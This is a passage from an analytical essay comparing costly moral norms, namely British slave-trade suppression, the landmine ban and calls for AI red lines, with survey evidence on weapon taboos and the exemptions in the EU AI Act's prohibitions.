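The governments that promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches wrote the promise themselves and gave up little by making it. Two older prohibitions are much harder to explain by self-interest. Britain spent sixty years suppressing a slave trade that it had dominated, and in the 1990s campaigners and medium-sized states created a treaty banning landmines that the United States refused to join. Campaigners for AI restrictions have no navy like Britain's and few victims to point to, but they use some of the same methods.

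### Britain gives up the slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies soon grew 55 percent of the world's sugar. Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies, and tried to make other countries stop trading slaves. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

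| Source of loss | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Income from trading slaves and supplying slave traders | 0.55% |
| Fall in exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Fall in exports to Britain's West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Lost income from shipping sugar | 0.23% |
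| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| **Total as published** | **1.78%** |

The rows actually add up to 1.95 percent. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the slave trade row.

The historian Alan Lester objects that people who want to celebrate the navy quote the total as if it were the cost of the patrols, which took only 0.05 percent. Nearly all the rest is compensation, higher sugar prices and income Britain might have earned. The correction is fair, but lost income matters a great deal for the interest explanation, which predicts that a state will not give up a trade that enriches it. Most of the loss, however, came from Britain's own withdrawal from slavery and the slave trade, so the figures are better evidence that Britain paid heavily to obey the norm than that it paid heavily to spread it.

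Spreading the norm also hurt Britain diplomatically. Its searches of foreign ships led to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and helped sour relations with France for several years. The naval bases it acquired in West Africa were thousands of miles from its main trade routes and had almost no use beyond suppressing the slave trade, which is evidence against French and American critics' suspicion that Britain really wanted to control the seas. Britain was not simply handicapping its competitors either. By the late 1830s, cutting off their supply of slaves would mainly have made sugar more expensive, and almost the only British group that stood to gain was the West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence.

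The British public knew that abolition would be expensive. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Opponents of abolition energetically publicised its costs, and the abolitionists repeatedly proved too optimistic, as other countries did not follow Britain's example and free labour did not produce cheaper sugar.

### How a moral minority won

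Protestant Dissenters, mostly middle-class people who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the abolitionist movement. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of the same corruption, so ending slavery abroad was part of their reform programme at home. Kaufmann and Pape think this explains why they would sacrifice so much. Most Britons had come to believe that slavery was wrong, out of concern for distant strangers, long before many of them acted against it.

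After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 percent of voters. In elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties' vote shares differed by only 4 to 16 points, so neither party could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral minority's cause to win or keep power. In 1841 a government fell after it proposed cutting the duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves.

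The politicians were therefore pursuing their own interest in staying in office. Extending the interest explanation to cover this motive would save it only by dropping its main prediction, because the voters who demanded abolition were themselves paying for it. Votes in Parliament also suggest that principle mattered. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied attempts to end the patrols and found that ideology was the main factor in support for keeping them.

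Opposition to slavery did not always decide British policy. In 1846 Parliament equalized the duties on foreign and colonial sugar, and demand for slaves rose sharply in Brazil and Cuba. By the end of the decade, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 slaves a year, close to the highest level ever.

It is also easy to exaggerate what Britain achieved alone. Brazil outlawed the slave trade in 1831 but did not enforce the law. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil then suppressed the trade. Kaufmann and Pape count this as a British success and credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the Atlantic trade. But while the British navy could make slave trading more expensive, only Brazil's government could close the Brazilian market. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that force worked in 1850 largely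 because that government had become more capable and its leaders' calculations had changed.

Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because it is the most extreme one, and they know of no other that clearly qualifies. The case disproves the claim that powerful states never accept a costly norm, but it gives no reason to expect them to do so often. The abolitionists also succeeded by winning over the world's strongest naval power.

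### The landmine treaty

The campaign against landmines lacked the support of the strongest power, and it began by collecting evidence. In 1991 Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights reported that about one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb, mostly to mines. Red Cross surgeons described similar injuries elsewhere. Many of the victims were farmers and children who stepped on mines long after the fighting had ended. Keck and Sikkink consider norms most likely to emerge from this kind of harm, in which innocent people are injured and the causal chain is short and obvious.

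In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, with Jody Williams as coordinator. The campaign first worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members agreed in May 1996 on tighter limits on mines but not on a ban. That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Austria prepared a draft, and campaigners worked on the text with sympathetic diplomats while lobbying undecided governments.

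The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that endorsed the aim of a ban could take part fully, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for an exemption for Korea, a delay before the main obligations applied, and permission to keep some mines that protected anti-tank mines. Under the CCW's consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until it got these concessions, but in Oslo it won too little support and withdrew its proposals. About 120 states signed the treaty in December. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams later said the treaty showed that "small and middle powers can work together with civil society."

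According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, the treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines and requires members to clear mined land. It has no exemption for powerful states or for particular borders. By December 2025, 166 states had joined and 31 had not.

### Did the treaty change states that stayed out?

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, mainly because its defence department argued that it needed mines to protect South Korea. Yet it changed its conduct. CNA's *The work of the Mine Ban Treaty is unfinished* (2024) reports that American forces had used antipersonnel mines only once since 1991, in Afghanistan, and that the country had not made or transferred any since 1997.

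Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, explains this by "rhetorical entrapment", in which campaigners exploit the gap between what officials say and do. In 1994, before the treaty existed, President Bill Clinton called for the eventual elimination of landmines. Once American officials agreed that mines did unacceptable harm, they had to keep defending the ones they retained. Successive governments made concessions to reduce the criticism, and by 2014 the Obama administration had adopted nearly the whole ban outside Korea.

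The interest explanation is simpler. It holds that the United States gave up a weapon it hardly needed, because American forces had aircraft, sensors and precision weapons that could do much of what mines did. But the defence department fought for an exemption, so it evidently saw some value in mines. The two explanations are compatible if campaigners can change a government's policy when the military loss is moderate but not when it is large.

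The Trump administration loosened US landmine policy in 2020, and in November 2024 the Biden administration decided to send mines to Ukraine, a decision that protesters denounced at a treaty conference in Cambodia, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Landmine Monitor also reports extensive use by Russia and Myanmar, neither of which had joined the treaty, while five European members near Russia were withdrawing. The treaty seems to have influenced a state that cared about its allies' opinion and had other weapons, and to have had little effect on governments fighting a war that had already damaged their reputations.

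### Who decides which harms get a campaign

Landmines injured many people, but so did other weapons that never had a comparable campaign. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, investigated why activists took up landmines and blinding lasers but for years gave much less attention to depleted uranium shells and autonomous weapons. She argues that a few central organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups, journalists and officials look to these organisations' agendas to judge which issues deserve attention, according to a passage by Carpenter in Jose (2017), *Not completely the new normal*. They follow when a gatekeeper adopts an issue, and issues the gatekeepers decline usually stay obscure.

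Autonomous weapons are a good example. A small committee of roboticists and philosophers had been warning about them since 2009, with little effect. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban in November 2012 and helped to launch the Stop Killer Robots campaign the following spring. By the end of 2013, the CCW had put the subject on its agenda, although the weapons had not become much more harmful in those few months.

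Carpenter's finding fits neither explanation well. Two weapons can do similar harm and get very different amounts of attention, and the organisations that choose between them are not great powers. But hubs have limited staff, need to protect their credibility and prefer causes they think they can win. If they avoid proposals that strong states are certain to reject, powerful interests will influence the agenda before any government has to object. This influence would be very hard to detect, because a campaign that never starts leaves no votes or drafts.

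### Rival campaigns and defenders of the old rules

Campaigners also face organised opponents. Clifford Bob, who studied conflicts over gun control and gay rights, argues that global campaigns commonly provoke rival campaigns that build their own cross-border alliances and use the same methods. In 2005, for example, Brazil held a referendum on banning the sale of guns to civilians. Gun owners' groups, with advice from the American National Rifle Association, presented gun ownership as a right that the state wanted to take away, and about 64 percent of voters rejected the ban. This result is hard to explain by studying only the people who proposed the ban.

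Alan Bloomfield calls people who defend the existing rules "norm antipreneurs" and thinks they usually start with an advantage. They can use procedures such as a veto, or argue that nothing needs to change and that the proposed norm would do harm. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia relied on procedures and the United States mainly on these arguments.

Defenders of existing norms are not always powerful. After American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the United States acted as a norm entrepreneur, trying to establish that targeted killing could be acceptable. Jose describes how Human Rights Watch defended the existing norm by warning that China and Russia could cite the same reasoning to kill exiles in New York or London. The group failed to stop the practice but obtained some of the limits it wanted.

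### Two calls for limits on AI

Scientists were the first prominent campaigners for international limits on the most capable AI. In March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award for computing, joined a call for "red lines" at a meeting in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was a partner in the event, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), so the proposal had support from researchers in both leading AI countries.

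The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025. Its main organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced it at the United Nations (Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)). The French centre and The Future Society call themselves independent non-profits, which would rule out government control but doesn't show who funds their work. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Hinton, Bengio, several former heads of state and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the signatories.

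*Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, threats to security, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It does not mention autonomous weapons, AI's environmental costs or the concentration of power in a few companies. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 but does not draw any, so by Jurkovich's test it proposes a negotiation and not yet a norm. Leaving the red lines open probably made the call easier to sign, because people who disagree about whether pandemics or unemployment should come first can all support deciding later.

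The text also says that red lines should build on companies' voluntary commitments. This could help campaigners, because a company that has promised something in public will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring the same thing. But it could also let the leading companies decide where the lines go. Turning their existing promises into law would cost them little and might impose new expenses on smaller competitors. There is no sign that the organisers intended this, and the outcome would depend on whether governments went further than the companies' promises.

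In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a narrower demand. Its statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people with opposing politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The institute's largest known donation was cryptocurrency given in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network.

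The harms in this statement range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. Nearly all of them are in the future, and the ban would not address any harm that existing systems already cause. The ban is closer to a norm than the red lines call because it specifies an act, although nobody has settled how to measure scientific consensus or public support.

Hinton and Bengio signed all three appeals, which suggests that a few famous scientists now do for AI restrictions some of what Human Rights Watch did for restrictions on weapons. Their endorsement makes journalists and officials take a danger seriously. It may also draw attention to the dangers that interest computer scientists most, such as loss of control, and away from those a trade union or refugee organisation would choose.

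### How governments responded

No government adopted either text as policy. Two days after the launch of the red lines call, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. This ruled out much of what the call asked for, though he was not answering it directly. By early December 2026, less than a month before the call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it sought. The superintelligence statement had more influence on legislators, since members of the US Congress proposed a ban in 2026, but the ban did not become law.

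The landmine campaign offers only limited guidance for restricting superintelligence. Its supporters could collect photographs and hospital records, while campaigners against superintelligence have no injuries to document. More importantly, many states that joined the landmine treaty had mines to destroy. But over a hundred governments could renounce superintelligence without affecting a single project, because the companies most likely to build it are in the United States and China.

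The abolitionists' route through domestic politics may be more realistic. Kaufmann and Pape expect moral minorities to succeed when elections are close, when they could support more than one party, and when their cause is part of a domestic reform programme. Worries about children, jobs and the power of technology companies are domestic issues, and people on both the left and the right signed the superintelligence statement. But the Dissenters voted as a bloc and were willing to bring down a government over slavery. Signing a statement demands much less, and there is no good evidence yet that many people vote mainly on AI.

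### A company against its own government

Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think this difference makes arms control harder. Leading the development also gives companies a chance to set rules for armies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use, and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those terms.

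Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. He also said that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets on their own, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians.

The department replied that it had no interest in either practice and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and an army needs to know before a crisis that its equipment will work. But the argument is less convincing as a reason to reject limits on things the department said it did not want to do.

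On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

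Anthropic's refusal passes the cost test better than most government pledges on military AI, because the company risked a large contract and its business with other defence suppliers. It also gained from the publicity, which it could hardly have counted on, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The rules were narrower than the publicity suggested. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans. Amodei accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might eventually be necessary for defence, so the company was asking for a delay until the technology improved, not a permanent prohibition.

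The two companies' agreements and demands sounded similar, which suggests the dispute was largely about who would interpret the limits. Powerful governments had shown the same concern when they rejected UN resolutions on military AI but privately made similar promises. If the department had accepted Anthropic's terms, the company could have decided that a particular operation broke them.

Anthropic's position also had the weakness that competitors could take the business it gave up. The abolitionists had faced the same problem when Britain left the slave trade in 1807 and American, French and Spanish merchants took over its markets. The Defense Department likewise found another supplier within hours. Britain could send warships after its competitors, but a company has to persuade its rivals to follow the same rule or get a government to impose it.

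## Survey experiments on whether taboos follow harm

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite polls in which most people oppose "killer robots". The polls have some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". But a simple poll cannot show whether people object to the weapon itself or to the deaths they expect it to cause. Historical evidence rarely separates the two either. Richard Price considered chemical weapons no more terrible than weapons that armies were free to use, but researchers cannot rerun the First World War with different weapons and the same number of casualties. They can, however, ask people to imagine attacks that differ in only one respect.

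### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people compare options with several features, and a computer sets each feature at random. Suppose a respondent reads about two American strikes on a Russian weapons factory, one with conventional weapons and the other with chemical weapons. Each has a 65 percent chance of destroying the factory, and each would kill "some" people. If the respondent prefers the conventional strike, the reason must involve the weapon, because nothing else in the descriptions differs.

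Most pairs differ in several features at once, so a single answer shows little about the effect of any one feature. But over thousands of answers, chemical and conventional strikes are about equally likely to be deadly, to succeed, or to hit a given country. These differences cancel out, and the remaining gap in approval is the average effect of the weapon. The same answers show the separate effects of casualties and of the chance of success.

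Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, used this method in January 2023 with 1,046 American adults, recruited online with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In their scenario, Japan is fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a factory that arms enemy warships. Respondents read a short summary of each type of weapon, then judged ten pairs of strikes. They rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval) and chose one from each pair. The strikes varied in target, weapon, chance of success and deaths, with 72 possible combinations.

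The table shows how changing one feature of a strike affects approval. The baseline, a conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65 percent chance of success and "some" deaths, has an approval score of about 2.84.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber weapons | +0.06 (could be chance) |
| Cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Chemical weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological weapons | −0.76 |
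| Nuclear weapons | −0.91 |
| 95 percent chance of success | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths | −0.57 |
| Chinese target | −0.03 (could be chance) |

In the example above, the conventional strike would score 2.84 and the chemical strike about 2.11. The type of weapon could matter more than the number of deaths. A conventional strike that killed "a massive amount of" people would score about 2.27, higher than a chemical or nuclear strike that killed only "some".

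Allison and colleagues nevertheless conclude that casualties mattered most. Respondents' own accounts support this, since 71 percent called the number of casualties very important and 58 percent said the same of the weapon type. The ratings don't clearly support it, because switching to a nuclear weapon lowered approval more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" did. The comparison also depends on the wording, since "a massive amount" could mean five hundred people or five hundred thousand. A wider range of exact numbers might have made casualties look more important.

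The result for effectiveness is clearer. Respondents were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65 percent chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95 percent chance. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed, 76 percent still chose the non-nuclear one, which was seven times more likely to fail, as Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* points out.

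### What the weapon's name tells people

Allison and colleagues think words like "nuclear" and "chemical" work as mental shortcuts that trigger moral judgements. If so, the harm explanation is incomplete, because people condemn some weapons more than others even when the number of deaths is the same.

But respondents may not have believed that the nuclear and conventional strikes killed the same number of people. A nuclear strike that kills only "some" people is hard to imagine, and respondents might reasonably have assumed radiation sickness and contaminated land too, so the experiment held constant the stated deaths but not all the harm they expected. The results offer some evidence of this. Raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" cut approval by 0.72 points for a conventional strike but by only 0.30 for a nuclear one, perhaps because respondents had assumed mass deaths from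 the start. Nuclear strikes were also already near the bottom of the scale, so their scores had less room to fall.

The best comparison is between strikes that both kill "a massive amount of" people, because respondents have less room to imagine additional deaths. The nuclear strike still scored about 0.70 points lower than the conventional one, compared with 1.11 points lower when both killed "some" people. Expected deaths may explain part of the aversion to nuclear weapons, but probably not all of it.

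Fear of retaliation could explain some of the rest. Allison and colleagues doubt this because about 87 percent of respondents expected a significant Chinese counterattack after a conventional strike, and nearly the same share expected one after a chemical strike. However, they did not ask how severe the counterattack would be. Someone who expects a missile in return for a missile and a nuclear bomb in return for a nuclear bomb would predict a significant counterattack both times and still have a good reason to prefer conventional weapons.

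The ranking doesn't fit American interests very well either. Respondents were most averse to nuclear weapons, which their government keeps in large numbers and refuses to ban. More than two-thirds strongly supported bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Fewer than a third strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions, which is closer to official policy, since the United States has not joined the treaty banning them.

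### When nuclear weapons work better

Earlier experiments found much weaker resistance to nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about attacking an al-Qaeda affiliate, and many preferred a nuclear strike when it was more likely to work than a conventional one. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead to nuclear attacks on the United States, so they worried more about their own safety than about the victims.

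In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran that resembled President Truman's situation in 1945. A majority would have approved of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Approval of killing a hundred foreign civilians for each soldier saved is hard to reconcile with a taboo in the strict sense.

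The experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. Al-Qaeda and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China and Russia could. Allison and colleagues also offered several non-nuclear weapons, and sometimes made the nuclear strike less effective than the alternatives. Their scenario had lower stakes, since most Americans care less about a factory supplying an ally's enemy than about the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Allison and colleagues accept that the public might care more about effectiveness after an attack on American territory.

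These findings are compatible if people dislike nuclear weapons but will accept their use when the stakes are high enough. Even in the 2023 experiment, respondents picked the nuclear strike about a third of the time. This doesn't mean that a third of Americans favour nuclear war, because respondents had to pick one of two options and the alternative was sometimes chemical or biological. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which describes experiments with variations of the Iran scenario, concludes that there is no general human approach to nuclear use, since answers depended heavily on the context and the person. A leader's choice in a crisis could therefore differ greatly from the average survey response.

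### Gas and nuclear weapons compared

It is also unclear which weapons people dislike most. *The lesser evil?* (Smetana and colleagues, 2023) found that Americans were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues found slightly more aversion to nuclear weapons. They suggest that people in the earlier experiment may have associated gas with "rogue" states, which their own scenario did not prompt people to do.

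If that is correct, part of the stigma concerns who uses a weapon rather than what it does to people. This would support the interest explanation, since the reputation of gas as a "weapon of the weak" benefits states with better weapons. But the explanation for the different results is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varies the attacker's identity. In a separate study of insincere opposition, Blair, Chu and Schwartz also found that not every professed objection to gas is deeply held.

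Soldiers in the Second World War had more reason to take the question seriously. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) analyses a declassified 1944 survey of a representative sample of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91 percent supported using gas against Japan, but only 24 percent wanted to use it first, while 67 percent supported it only in retaliation, which suggests there was some norm against first use.

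Most of these soldiers therefore took much the same position as the governments that kept large stocks of gas but held back from using it in Europe. The survey cannot show whether they thought first use was wrong or simply wanted to avoid being gassed themselves. It does show that a rule can restrain people who would readily break it once the enemy did.

Soldiers who had been exposed to tear gas in training were less willing than the others to use chemical weapons. Tear gas does little lasting damage, so the effect probably came more from the unpleasant experience than from a judgement about how many people gas kills. This fits the harm explanation only if harm includes what it feels like to be a victim. It may help explain why campaigners have relied so much on photographs and survivors' testimony, which let people imagine an injury they have never had.

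### Would people accept a more accurate killer robot?

Charli Carpenter found that about 55 percent of American adults opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz then tested how firm that opposition was. Support rose when he told people that the weapons would be more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter argued that the experiment had pushed respondents to think only about military advantages, so it measured when people will depart from their moral concerns rather than what those concerns are. Horowitz defended the study in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

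The objection is sound if the aim is to identify the public conscience. It matters less for predicting whether a ban would keep its support, because a government that wanted these weapons would tell voters about the advantages Horowitz described.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested whether accuracy affects people's preference between human-controlled and autonomous drones. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone whose human pilot picked the target or one whose software did. Both kept the troops out of danger, so saving soldiers was not a reason to prefer either. The researchers varied what respondents read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

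Only 7 percent of respondents chose the autonomous drone when they had no information about risk. The published odds ratios imply that this share rose to about 13 percent when both drones were equally likely to hit civilians, and to roughly 60 percent when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to. When the piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians, the share was about 65 percent, but that last increase could be due to chance.

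Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from a belief that machines make more mistakes than humans. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no risk figures guessed that an autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 percent of the time and a piloted drone about 37 percent. Information about harm to civilians changed most people's choice, which supports the harm explanation in this case.

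About a third of respondents still preferred the human pilot when the machine was much safer. Some probably objected on principle. One participant who had received no risk information wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands." But others may not have believed the figures, so a third is an upper estimate of the share who would never accept the more accurate machine.

Two common arguments against autonomous weapons, about accountability and human dignity, had less influence. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not increase support, although 57 percent of respondents in another survey thought legal responsibility would be harder to assign for an autonomous drone. People who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the machine, but 71 percent of respondents saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer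 program and by a remote pilot, so campaigners' appeals to dignity may matter less to voters than to philosophers.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Morally opposed?*, based on two American surveys. They found that moral conviction was common, but people opposed autonomous weapons for different reasons, and some opposition depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Even a strong conviction can depend on facts, so someone who passionately opposes a weapon because it kills children may change their mind on learning that it kills fewer of them.

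The evidence on whether autonomy reduces blame is mixed. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that approval of a strike fell as the weapon became more autonomous, but that people blamed commanders and operators just as much for civilian deaths. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer found that people blamed the operator less. If that result holds up, autonomous weapons could give armies some political protection even if the public dislikes them.

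### Outside the United States

Most of these experiments used American respondents, who may be unusual. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues compared respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the Boko Haram scenario probably did not distort the earlier result much. Support for autonomous weapons was highest in China.

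In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain and five European Union countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

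This result is compatible with the 7 percent of Americans who chose the autonomous drone, because the questions were different. People can consider a weapon tolerable and still prefer one with a human pilot when they have the choice. The system in the nine-country survey was also defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition. A campaigner and a defence ministry could therefore cite different polls accurately to support opposing positions.

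Jungherr and colleagues also expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more likely to support it. One possible reason is that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous don't want their enemies to be the only ones who have it. A Gallup poll of Americans fits this explanation. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it, but that opinions changed when people imagined a rival country working on them. Fear of harm can therefore increase support for a weapon as well as for a ban, at least while nobody trusts the other side to comply.

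Neither international study included Russia or Israel, which both voted against negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in 2026. The nine-country survey also left out Ukraine, India and Turkey. So there is little comparable evidence on public opinion in several of the countries whose armies have the most to lose from a ban.

### From opinion to policy

Respondents face no consequences for approving an imaginary strike. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) complain that the best-known nuclear experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. The scenarios also leave out much of the debate that would surround a real decision. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the military chiefs are silent in Sagan's experiments, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out if a government seriously considered a nuclear attack. Public debate could strengthen people's opposition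 to a strike, or a popular president could persuade them to drop it.

People may also take their views from the governments those views are supposed to restrain. After the Biden administration decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, more Democrats came to support the decision than opposed it, while most Republicans opposed it. It seems unlikely that voters in the two parties disagreed that much about what cluster munitions do to people. Similarly, a survey taken decades after a ban cannot show whether public revulsion caused the ban or resulted from it.

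Public opinion has some influence on officials. Allison and colleagues cite an experiment in which British members of parliament changed their views on international issues after seeing polling data, and another in which public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force. But changing officials' views in an experiment is much easier than changing policy. Strong public support for limits on submarines in the 1920s did not stop the United States from ignoring those limits in its war with Japan.

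The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is a more recent example. In a February 2026 poll published by ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, 53 percent of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to forbid uses such as autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while 29 percent thought companies should have to give the military full access. *New Poll* (2026) describes a March poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which about three-quarters of American adults supported limits on these uses. The administration still punished Anthropic for insisting on such limits.

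## Exemptions in the bans on civilian uses of AI

Polls and a company's contract terms both failed to make the American government accept limits on how it uses AI. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses outright, but European governments bargained hard over whether it would bind their own police and intelligence services. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act covers 27 states and any foreign company that sells AI systems there, so it comes closer to an international norm than most domestic laws do.

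The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, and the directly elected European Parliament each prepared their own version, and the two agreed on a compromise in December 2023. Many of the drafts and some minutes have since become public, and they often show who asked for an exemption.

### What the Act forbids

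Article 5 now lists ten forbidden practices. Four apply to nearly everyone who sells or uses AI:

- manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras

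Four other bans concern surveillance and policing, and have more qualifications. Nobody may use AI to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use biometric data, such as images of faces, to deduce a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, but the ban exempts categorising such data in law enforcement. Nobody may use AI to predict, based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes. The EU added the last two bans, on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material, in 2026.

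The exceptions let police use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions.

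None of the AI Act's ten bans applies to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes," according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An intelligence service that made a sexual deepfake to blackmail a foreign official would not break the AI Act, though it might break other laws.

### Who asked for the exemptions

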